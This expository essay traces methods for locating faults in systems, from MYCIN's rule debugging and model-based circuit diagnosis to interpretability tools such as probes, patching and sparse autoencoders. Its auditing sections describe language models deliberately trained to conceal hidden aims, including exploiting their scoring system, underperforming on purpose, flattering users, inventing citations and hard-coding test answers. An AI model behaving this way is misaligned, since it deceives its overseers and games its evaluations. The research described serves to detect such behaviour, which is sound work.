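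The search can be systematic because a conclusion reached by backward chaining can go wrong in only a few ways. A rule may be mistaken or missing, or one of its premises may have the wrong value, in which case the search moves down a level. The engineer with the boiler rules used the same method on a much smaller scale. However, Davis planted the fault in the TEIRESIAS session by deleting a rule, which he chose because restoring it would show as many of the program's abilities as possible. The session shows how the search works, but not how often it succeeds on faults that nobody planted.

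TEIRESIAS depends heavily on things it doesn't check. It assumes that the inference procedure is sound, relies on the expert to judge each rule it displays, and treats the existing rules as a good guide to what a new rule should look like. In this session, it found that similar rules usually include a premise about where the organism entered the body, so it offered to add one to Rule 383. It filled in "gastrointestinal tract" from the patient's record, and the expert agreed to the addition.

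Davis calls this a plausible guess and admits that the right premise might be more general. If it is, Rule 383 will wrongly fail to apply to some future patient whose infection entered by another route. Rerunning the current case could not reveal this error, and Davis only briefly considered how a new rule affects the rest of the rule base. He thought the method worked best late in development, when only one or a few rules were missing.

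TEIRESIAS prompts anyone who adds a rule to give a reason, because MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by an old rule and wondered why anyone had added it. The reason recorded for Rule 383 is that MYCIN had failed to conclude the category, which allowed Rule 184 to produce a wrong conclusion. This describes the bug that Rule 383 fixes but gives no medical reason to believe the rule.

### What the rules left out

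MYCIN gave good advice without medical reasons for its rules. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's choice of drugs in ten cases of meningitis with the choices of nine human prescribers: five Stanford specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident, a medical student and, counted as one, the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight independent specialists rated the choices without knowing which were MYCIN's. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for the student.

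Ten cases of a single disease are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The experts' low scores suggest that specialists disagreed about the right treatment, so there was no exact specification for MYCIN to meet. The test covered the program's prescriptions, not its explanations. The group had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did.

MYCIN's success made its rules seem like good teaching material. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, built GUIDON, a program that used the rules to discuss cases with medical students. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

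One rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. A trace can show that this rule excluded the drug, but not the reason for the rule, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule and accept the discoloured teeth if nothing else will save a child's life.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules were correct. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not reporting steps they had consciously taken. So such reasons were not missing from the system simply because its authors forgot to type them in.

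The rules also concealed MYCIN's strategy. Rule 535 gives evidence for two organisms if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic. Logically, these five premises have equal standing and their order doesn't matter, but they do different jobs in the program. Only alcoholism is evidence for the organisms. The early premises are ordered so that MYCIN establishes that there is meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, which is part of a strategy of working from the general to the specific. The age premise stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. If the last two premises were swapped, the rule would support the same conclusions, but MYCIN would ask about alcoholism before checking the patient's age.

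*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes how this led GUIDON to correct a student who was right. The student suggested that *Neisseria meningitidis* was infecting a 34-year-old patient and gave the patient's age as evidence. GUIDON replied that age was not evidence for this. MYCIN did have a rule linking *Neisseria* with ages from 15 to 55, but it had not yet drawn the conclusion because other premises of the rule were still unsettled. GUIDON could not distinguish this rule, in which age was evidence, from Rule 535, in which age only controlled when the rule applied.

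The order of MYCIN's questions does not always reflect a strategy. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in the order people entered them, so the only reason one question comes before another may be that the first question's rule has a lower number.

All this made the program hard to maintain. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that people other than the original authors found the rules hard to modify. His evidence is the project's own experience rather than a controlled comparison. When he reorganised the rules, he needed many hours with their authors to untangle them. He also found that the meanings of terms had drifted. "Significance", for example, had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. The program's advice could remain correct while its terms became vague, so good performance did not reveal the problem.

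MYCIN therefore had explicit rules but no explicit theory of its task, which would explain how infections arise and how a doctor should search among the possibilities. Its designers had stated a theory only of the reasoning procedure, which was backward chaining with certainty factors. A trace identifies the rules that produced a conclusion, but judging whether those rules are good requires knowing the design rationale. TEIRESIAS could lead the expert to Rule 184, but the expert had to judge whether it was sound.

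Clancey gives an example of what a theory of the task adds. A form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* unexpectedly appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally had to travel to the San Joaquin Valley to be exposed to the fungus, but unusual winds had carried it to them. A rule that checked for travel to the valley would have failed for these patients, and its trace would have looked normal. A doctor who knows that travel matters only because it exposes people to the fungus can see that the wind exposed them too.

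### Putting the reasons into the system

One remedy is to attach reasons to existing rules. Clancey describes a program that restated the evidence in 40 meningitis rules as steps in an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics have weak defences and can inhale secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs.

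Clancey considered making MYCIN reason through these steps directly, but noted that doctors can't observe many of them and often use the diagnosis to infer how an organism entered the body. He concluded that a causal theory is useful for checking a diagnosis and handling unusual cases, but that following it isn't always a good way to reach a diagnosis.

To make the strategy explicit, he and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN. They based its procedure on the teaching of Tim Beckett, a physician who told students to ask general questions before narrowing down, and to think of serious causes as well as common ones. NEOMYCIN represents this advice as metarules, which are rules about how to use medical knowledge and contain no medical terms. One metarule is to pursue any unusual causes of the disease being considered. The program stores the medical knowledge separately, including the unusual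 causes of bacterial meningitis. When a user types WHY, NEOMYCIN can give the diagnostic task behind a question, where MYCIN could give only a rule.

NEOMYCIN still lacked the causal reasons for its medical rules, and some of its strategy remained implicit in the order of its metarules. Making more of the program explicit did not always help. In one version, a colleague of Clancey's rewrote the metarule interpreter as a set of logical rules. That version ran about ten times more slowly, and Clancey found the procedure too obscure to read or maintain.

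William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) derives a program from the facts and principles that justify it. His example was a program that advises on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. The designer supplies medical facts, such as that too much digitalis and too little potassium in the blood can both lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm. The designer also supplies general principles, such as that a program should check for anything that makes a drug more dangerous and reduce the dose if it finds it. An automatic programmer combines the two to produce code that asks for the potassium level and lowers the dose if that level is low. XPLAIN records this derivation, so if a doctor asks why the program asks for the potassium level, it can explain that low potassium can lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm as too much digitalis.

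Like MYCIN's traces, XPLAIN's reasons are accurate because they are records, in this case of how the instruction got into the program. But they are only as true as the medical facts and principles the designer entered. Someone has to be able to state those facts and principles first, which may be hard in fields where experts can't justify the rules they follow.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), published ten years after his main paper, Clancey revised some of his conclusions. He still defended separating medical knowledge from diagnostic strategy. But he now preferred to call a rule's justification a design rationale, rather than an objective account of why the rule is correct, and wanted it to cite the shortcomings of the previous version in light of how people had used it. He had once hoped that better representations would stop terms from broadening as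 "significance" had, but now thought such broadening was an inherent part of changing a representation.

Clancey also saw a drawback in spelling out principles. Suppose designers limit the advice "ask general questions" to exact conditions, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program then needs information on whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it no longer applies the advice in other situations where it might help.

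He had come to think that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of the people who use it. In hindsight, he would have had medical students try to find new cases from the clinic that MYCIN got wrong, and explain why it failed. These are one researcher's untested reflections, but they lend some support to Muehlhauser's suggestion that a system's transparency comes partly from outside it.

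By this later standard, the note that TEIRESIAS stored with Rule 383 was a good start on a design rationale, because it identified the patient, the wrong conclusion and the rule that produced it. But an engineer checking whether the premise about the gastrointestinal tract belonged in the rule would still have needed a theory of how gut bacteria get into the blood.

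## Locating a fault by comparing a system with a model of it

MYCIN's rules recorded which infections doctors had learned to expect from which signs. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) contrasts this with diagnosis that needs no record of past failures. The engineer has only a description of a device, including what each part does when it works, and an observation of what the device did. If the observation conflicts with the description, something is broken, and the engineer can work out which parts could be responsible.

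This method, called model-based diagnosis, gives the most exact form of the claim that a theory of a system lets people find its faults. Here the theory is the device's design.

### Conflicts and diagnoses

The method uses a few terms:

- A component is a part that the engineer treats as a single unit, either normal or abnormal.
- An observation is a statement of what somebody has measured, such as the inputs and outputs of a circuit.
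- A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given the design and the observation.
- A hitting set, for a collection of sets, is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. It is minimal if it stops being a hitting set when any member is removed.

Reiter writes $AB(c)$ for "component $c$ is abnormal". If $SD$ is the description of the system and $OBS$ the observation, a diagnosis is a minimal set $\Delta$ of components for which

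$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{\neg AB(c) : c \in \text{COMPONENTS} - \Delta\}$$

is consistent. In words, if the engineer stops assuming that the parts in $\Delta$ work, and goes on assuming that all the others do, the contradiction disappears. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Every conflict set contains at least one broken part, so a diagnosis must include a member of each. And once a set includes a member of each, the parts outside it no longer contain a whole conflict set, so they can all be normal.

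De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, illustrate the method with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. The multipliers compute $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, which the adders combine into the outputs $F$ and $G$:

- M1: $X = A \times C$
- M2: $Y = B \times D$
- M3: $Z = C \times E$
- A1: $F = X + Y$
- A2: $G = Y + Z$

The inputs are $A=3$, $B=2$, $C=2$, $D=3$ and $E=3$. Each multiplier should therefore give 6 and each adder 12. The engineer measures $F=10$ and $G=12$.

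The prediction that $F$ would be 12 relied on M1, M2 and A1, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set. The value of $G$ is correct, but it yields a conflict set too. Suppose M1 and A1 work. Then $X$ is 6, and since $F$ is 10, $Y$ must be 4. If M3 and A2 also work, $Z$ is 6 and $G$ should be 10. It is actually 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict set.

M1 belongs to both conflict sets, and so does A1, so each is a diagnosis by itself. M2 belongs only to the one derived from $F$, and needs a partner from the other, either M3 or A2. This gives four minimal diagnoses, each of which implies particular values inside the circuit:

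| Diagnosis | X | Y | Z | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | 4 | 6 | 6 | M1 gives 4 instead of 6 |
| {A1} | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1 gives 10 instead of 12 |
| {M2, M3} | 6 | 4 | 8 | M2 gives 2 too little and M3 gives 2 too much |
| {M2, A2} | 6 | 4 | 6 | M2 gives 2 too little and A2 adds 2 too much |

The diagnosis did not require a list of the ways a multiplier can fail, although knowing them helps. If broken multipliers always gave 0, a fault in M1 or M2 would have made $F$ equal 6 rather than 10, and only {A1} would remain.

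### Choosing the next measurement

The engineer can now open the circuit and measure $X$, $Y$ or $Z$. De Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty about which diagnosis is right. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of diagnosis $i$. When every diagnosis predicts a value for the quantity, the expected fall in entropy is simply

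$$-\sum_k p(v_k)\log p(v_k),$$

where $p(v_k)$ is the probability that the measurement will give the value $v_k$. The most useful measurement is therefore the one whose result is hardest to guess.

Suppose each component fails independently with probability 0.01. A particular single fault is then 99 times as likely as a particular double fault. If the four diagnoses in the table are the only possibilities, {M1} and {A1} each have a probability of 0.495, and the two double faults 0.005 each. Measuring $X$ will give 4 with probability 0.495 and 6 with probability 0.505, so on average it provides almost exactly one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. $Y$ will be 6 with probability 0.99, so measuring it provides only 0.08 bits on average, and measuring $Z$ provides 0.05. The full calculation by de Kleer and Williams, which also includes larger sets of broken parts, ranks the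 three measurements in the same order.

De Kleer and Williams then follow an unlikely case in which M2 and A2 are both broken. The engineer measures $X$ and gets 6, which rules out M1 as the only broken part and raises the probability of {A1} to 0.942. They suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate approaches a threshold such as 0.9, and advise a higher threshold where a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. An engineer who stopped at 0.942 would replace a working adder. Measuring $Y$ next would give 4, which proves that M2 is broken, and measuring $Z$ would then bring the probability of {M2, A2} to 0.970. The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the failure rates used and on the assumption that parts fail independently.

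### From circuits to programs

De Kleer and Williams also consider four inverters in a row, each of which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. If the input is right and the final output is wrong, the best place to measure is between the second and third inverters. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, the best place is just after it.

Much the same search works on a program that runs in steps. Suppose a program runs 1,000 steps, each using the result of the one before, and turns a correct input into a wrong output. Someone who knows what each step should produce first checks the result of step 500. If it is wrong, there is a fault somewhere in steps 1 to 500. If it is right, there is a fault in steps 501 to 1,000, because those steps started from a correct value and ended with a wrong one. Either way, the remaining stretch is half as long and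 still starts with a correct value and ends with a wrong one, so the check can be repeated on it. Ten checks narrow 1,000 steps to one, whereas checking the steps in order could take 999.

Ehud Shapiro introduced this kind of search in 1982 as algorithmic debugging. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes how it works for programs whose steps form a tree. The debugger reruns the faulty computation and records every subcomputation with its result. An "oracle", usually the programmer, then tells the debugger whether particular results are as intended. Correct code can produce a wrong result if its own subcomputations gave it wrong values, so the debugger looks for a wrong result whose subcomputations all gave right ones.

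For example, a payroll program gives an employee too little take-home pay. The programmer confirms that the gross pay is right and the tax is wrong. The tax routine looked up a rate and an allowance, and both are right, so the fault must be in the routine itself.

Any tree with a wrong result at its root contains at least one such place, so the search always ends, but it can be long. If the main routine calls 999 others and none of them calls anything else, each correct answer eliminates only one of them.

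The questions can also be hard. Caballero and colleagues estimate the length of a session as the time to build the tree plus the time to answer each question. During the debugging of a compiler written in the language Mercury, the debugger produced a question more than 1,400 lines long. Ten questions like that could take longer to answer than hundreds of easy ones. *Divide-and-query and subterm dependency tracking in the Mercury declarative debugger* (MacLarty, Somogyi and Brown, 2005) adds that the method works well only for purely declarative programs, in which a procedure's result depends only on its inputs. According to Caballero and colleagues, algorithmic debugging had still not spread from universities to industry by 2017, despite a good number of tools. Recorded computations could take up gigabytes, and almost no debugger could handle concurrent programs, in which several processes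 run at once.

All this assumes an oracle who knows the intended result of each step. If the programmer knows only what the final output should be, they can still print the 999 intermediate values but have nothing to compare them with. The wrong output yields one conflict set containing all 1,000 steps, so each step is a minimal diagnosis by itself. If an earlier version of the program worked, the programmer can undo half of the changes made since then and run it again, because that test needs only the final output. Repeating this can locate the change that caused the fault, but it doesn't help with a program that never worked.

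People who train a network are usually in this position, because their examples give right answers only for the final output.

### A test in space

In May 1999 NASA tried model-based diagnosis on Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technologies. The diagnostic program, Livingstone, was part of an experimental control system called Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that Livingstone received the commands sent to the spacecraft's components and a summary of the sensor readings. It used a model of the spacecraft to infer each component's state and to recommend how to recover from a fault.

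Engineers simulated four failures, which JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes (JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory):

- A camera appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would use.
- An electronics unit appeared to have failed. Remote Agent restored it by reactivating it.
- A sensor appeared to have failed. Remote Agent correctly attributed the strange reading to the sensor and not to the device it monitored.
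- A thruster appeared to be stuck off. Remote Agent switched to another set of thrusters.

The sensor failure shows most clearly what a model contributes. An alarming reading could come from a fault in the device or in the sensor, and the reading alone is not enough to tell which. A model of how the device affects the rest of the spacecraft provides other predictions to check.

JPL reports that Remote Agent responded correctly to all four failures. But this was a flight test of about 35 hours, and engineers had chosen the failures in advance, so the result is little evidence of how Livingstone would have handled unexpected ones. The one real fault was a timing error in Remote Agent's own software, which had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground. Remote Agent listed possible causes, but the scientists found the error.

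The version of Livingstone that flew kept only one hypothesis at a time. Its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several and can revise earlier conclusions when new observations arrive, according to Tech Briefs. In the circuit example, a program that kept only one hypothesis would have chosen {A1} after the measurement of $X$ and discarded the correct answer.

### Limits of the method

The number of possible explanations rises steeply once more than one part may be broken. A device with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single faults, 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples. De Kleer and Williams reduce the work by storing only minimal diagnoses and concentrating on the most probable ones. They argue that one, two or three broken parts usually explain the symptoms, so in practice the computation tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults. That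 is manageable for moderately large devices, but such limited growth is not guaranteed. Siddiqi and Huang note that the number of diagnoses can be exponential in the number of components.

A more basic limit is that the method finds departures from the model, not mistakes in it. When they troubleshoot a circuit, de Kleer and Williams assume that the model is correct and that every discrepancy means a broken part. Suppose the designer should have specified an adder for M2 but specified a multiplier, and the factory followed the design. Every measurement then matches the model, so there is no conflict set and the only diagnosis is that nothing is broken. If the factory had instead noticed the mistake and fitted an adder, the engineer would blame the adder even though it was the correct part.

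De Kleer and Williams point out that scientists reason in the opposite direction, taking the world as given and treating a discrepancy as a fault in their theory. Some teaching programs reverse algorithmic debugging in a similar way. The program is known to be correct and the student acts as the oracle, so the search ends at the function the student has misunderstood. In each case, someone has to decide beforehand which side of the comparison to trust.

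The method requires a specification of each part, which trained networks lack. The weights and bias of each unit in network CD give an engineer an exact model of that unit, but this model predicts everything the unit does, including its contribution to the false alarm. If the engineer uses it as the system description, the observations never conflict with it, and the only diagnosis is again that nothing is broken. Only a separate statement of what D ought to do could produce a conflict.

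But the components don't have to be as small as units. De Kleer and Williams allow a component to be a whole process or a single step in a chain of reasoning. If one language model plans a piece of software, another writes it and a third tests it, each has a stated job, even though nobody has specified anything inside it. An engineer could check the plan first to find out whether to suspect the planner or the later models. The weak point is the specification, because "write a good plan" doesn't determine which plans are wrong. De Kleer and Williams also assume that a component behaves the same way throughout the diagnosis, but a language model may produce a different plan each time it receives the same request.

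## Reading the internal workings of a trained network

Model-based diagnosis needs a list of a system's parts and what each one does. A trained network doesn't come with such a list, so researchers try to work one out from the network itself. A single unit, the obvious place to start, seldom has one meaning.

### Three features in two units

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each unit in the layer. Geometrically, this list is an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit, and a feature is a direction in that space.

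Suppose a layer has only two units but has to carry three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it mentions boilers and whether it is in capitals. The layer can give each feature an arrow of length one, with angles of 120 degrees between them:

- French: (1, 0)
- boilers: (−0.5, 0.87)
- capitals: (−0.5, −0.87)

If several features are present, the activity is the sum of their arrows. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each number in the activity by the matching number in that feature's arrow, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with 0. A French text with neither of the other features gives the activity (1, 0). The totals are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The negative totals become 0, so the layer reads all three features correctly.

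A French text about boilers gives (0.5, 0.87). The next layer gets 0.5 for French, 0.5 for boilers and 0 for capitals, which are the right features at half strength. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel, so the activity is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them.

Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works well when features are rare. If each of the three features appears independently in 1 text in 100, two or more appear together in only about 3 texts in 10,000. Reserving one unit for French and the other for boilers would leave the capitals unrepresented in the 100 texts in 10,000 that contain them.

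In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks on made-up features. When the features were common, the networks gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and didn't store the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. The researchers suggest that a trained network may behave like an imagined, much larger network in which the same features don't interfere with each other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that in toy models that use their full capacity, features form groups with a regular geometry.

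An engineer who inspects the two units one at a time finds that the first is strongly positive for French and negative for boilers and capitals. The second is positive for boilers and negative for capitals. Neither unit tracks boilers alone, although the network has an exact direction for boilers. Networks in which each unit has one meaning would avoid this problem, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, reports that such networks have proved difficult to build.

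### Probes and patching

A linear probe is a classifier trained on one layer's activity on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Training produces a direction $w$ and a threshold $b$. The probe classifies a new request as harmful if $w \cdot x > b$, where $x$ is the layer's activity on that request.

Probes find only what someone thought to label, but a probe's failure can also be informative. No probe on the hidden units of network CD can distinguish an excessive temperature from high pressure with the valve shut, because C and D are both on in either case. This failure shows that the network has merged the two reasons for an alarm. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information it found, because information present in the activity may have no effect on the output.

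Activation patching tests whether one part of a network affects its output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies that part's activity from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run's output changes.

Patching can point to a unit that is working correctly instead of the faulty one. In the faulty version of CD, unit D never switches off. With high pressure, an open valve and a normal temperature, C and D are both on and the alarm sounds when it shouldn't. With low pressure and everything else the same, C is off, D is on and the alarm is silent. Copying C's value from the silent run into the false-alarm run stops the alarm, while copying D's value changes nothing because D is on in both. Patching therefore points to C, which causes the difference between the two runs but isn't broken. Copying D's value from a sound version of the network would expose the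 fault, but an engineer who had a sound version could simply install it.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find feature directions without any labels. It takes in the activity $x$ of one layer and gives out a longer list $f$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, along with an attempt to rebuild $x$ from that list:

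$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of $W_d$ is the arrow of one feature, with its length fixed at one. Training reduces the loss

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises long lists of strong features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

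Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild the two-unit layer's activity perfectly by copying it, with one entry for the positive part of each unit's value and another for the negative part, but these entries would not isolate any features. For a text about boilers, the copied strengths are 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. A single entry along the boiler arrow rebuilds the same activity with a total of 1, so the penalty is lower when the SAE uses the real feature.

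The same example shows where the errors come from. If the SAE has found all three arrows and reads them as the next layer does, then for a French text about boilers it gives the French and boiler features a strength of 0.5 each. Rebuilding the activity from these strengths gives (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the real (0.5, 0.87), so the SAE's features don't account for the other half.

The entries of a trained SAE have no names. Researchers usually show a language model the texts on which an entry is strongest and ask it to describe the entry, then check whether the description predicts the entry's strength on other texts.

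An attribution graph explains one output by showing which features were active on a single prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. For the false alarm in CD, the graph would trace 4 of the 8 points at the alarm unit to C and, through C, to the pressure. It would trace the other 4 to D and show that no input contributed to D, a clue that patching did not provide.

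In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a language model ends lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to compare the room left on the line with the length of the next word, then write the word if it fits or start a new line if it doesn't. Their graph of this computation showed a cascade of features that excite or inhibit one another. The explanation is satisfying, but the behaviour was already correct. Finding an unknown fault is harder, because the engineer doesn't know which prompt to trace.

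### Auditing games

To find out whether these tools help, researchers plant a fault and ask somebody else to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used further training to give a language model the aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored it, and to make it conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of four teams that did not know the aim found it. In a game Taylor and colleagues ran the same year, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

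Four teams are a small sample, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can repeat it from scratch as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One copy flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

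The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on 40,000 fictional documents that describe a model with the behaviour. They then trained each model not to reveal the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 56 models.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it named ten possible behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each model and tool.

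| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one trick for drawing out unguarded text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the target's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus batches of messages the target writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
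| Chat, plus batches of raw text that the target continues | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't examine the inside of the network. They use the same methods as the second row, but a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The five tools that read or alter the target's activity did best on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, and lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points where the concealment training was stronger. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The tool that pushed the target towards honesty made results worse because the target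 then often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these leads.

Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with an SAE, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another network's activity. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that only sample text.

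In another case, the SAE picked up features for the input and output formats of programming contests. These were highly relevant, because the model had been trained to hard-code the answers to test cases when a programming problem was impossible. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that recognising evidence for a known hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same features.

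Every target in this benchmark had a planted behaviour, so its scores don't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model. An engineer needs to know this because repairing a sound model can cause new faults. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a design that also includes sound models. Each flawed model answers in the same format as its sound counterpart, so that the format doesn't reveal which one is flawed.

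### When asking the model is enough

A tool for reading a model's internals may seem to work only because the model would have given the answer anyway. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance how honest each model's explanations would be. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. For example, a model might see ten facts about a situation and answer yes only if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false rule based on other facts, and a third were not trained to give explanations.

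An AI auditor saw ten cases with the model's answers, and sometimes the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool. It then had to predict the model's answers in 90 other cases. Write $S$ for the sample of ten cases, $E$ for the explanation and $T$ for the tool's output. If $A$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le A(S,E,T) - A(S,E) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; T \mid S, E, X)},$$

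where $X$ is a new case, $Y$ is the model's answer to it, and $I$ measures how much the tool adds to what the auditor can already work out about $Y$. If the explanation gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

The results fit this. When the explanations were true, asking for them did at least as well as every internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measure how much the balance between yes and no shifts when each of the ten facts changes slightly. SAEs, attribution graphs and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens applies the network's final conversion from activity to words at an earlier layer.

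Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool measures. The unsuccessful tools mostly detected which facts were in the prompt and their values. The network represents these facts, but most of them don't affect its answer. An auditor who finds that a model has represented "risk: 90" still doesn't know whether the model's rule uses risk.

These were small models with simple rules, which should have made the task easier. But training a rule into a model may also leave unusual traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the more often a model mentioned its planted bias, the more often an auditor found it by questioning (a rank correlation of 0.79). Success on planted faults therefore depends partly on how researchers plant them.

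### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of tool on natural behaviour, using an AI agent to search thousands of a model's responses for anything unexpected. In one case, Google's open model Gemma was explaining the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got this range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, often giving it as 2 to 9.

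When the agent renamed the arguments to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names, "max" and "min", had caused the error. The agent reached this convincing diagnosis by experimenting on the input, without inspecting the network.

Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test whether tools for reading a network's internal activity help predict its behaviour. A predictor read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. It could also query an SAE, an activation oracle, or a network trained to describe internal activity in ordinary language. None of the three improved its predictions, even when other models served as the predictor or after a night of automated attempts to improve how it used them.

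The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among changes that affected the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess at causes from what appeared together. Some tool outputs helped it, but others misled it about as much.

The predictors could read the network's activity but not alter it, so the result doesn't apply to patching. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Engineers have a practical reason to run the experiments, since the team's complete investigations cost only one or two dollars each.

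Some AuditBench models had an accidental fault that made them continue past the end of a reply and write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by having another model check 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted. They traced it to the training data, where about 11% of the relevant examples trained the models to write a user's message instead of a reply. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the worst model's rate of doing this fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. They identified the cause without finding which weights or features were responsible.

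### Google DeepMind's change of course

In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, one of the largest groups working on SAEs, published discouraging results on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that had not appeared in training. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data.

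Instead, an ordinary linear probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on new tricks. No single SAE feature matched it. Detectors that combined about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new tricks.

Some of the loss came from reconstruction error. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity scored about 0.002 lower on familiar data than one trained on the original activity, but 0.048 lower on new data. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases, where an engineer often most needs to find a fault.

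SAEs did help the team debug its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this pattern before training the probes, so the comparison understates what SAEs contributed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results in such tasks with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong enough alternative for comparison, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

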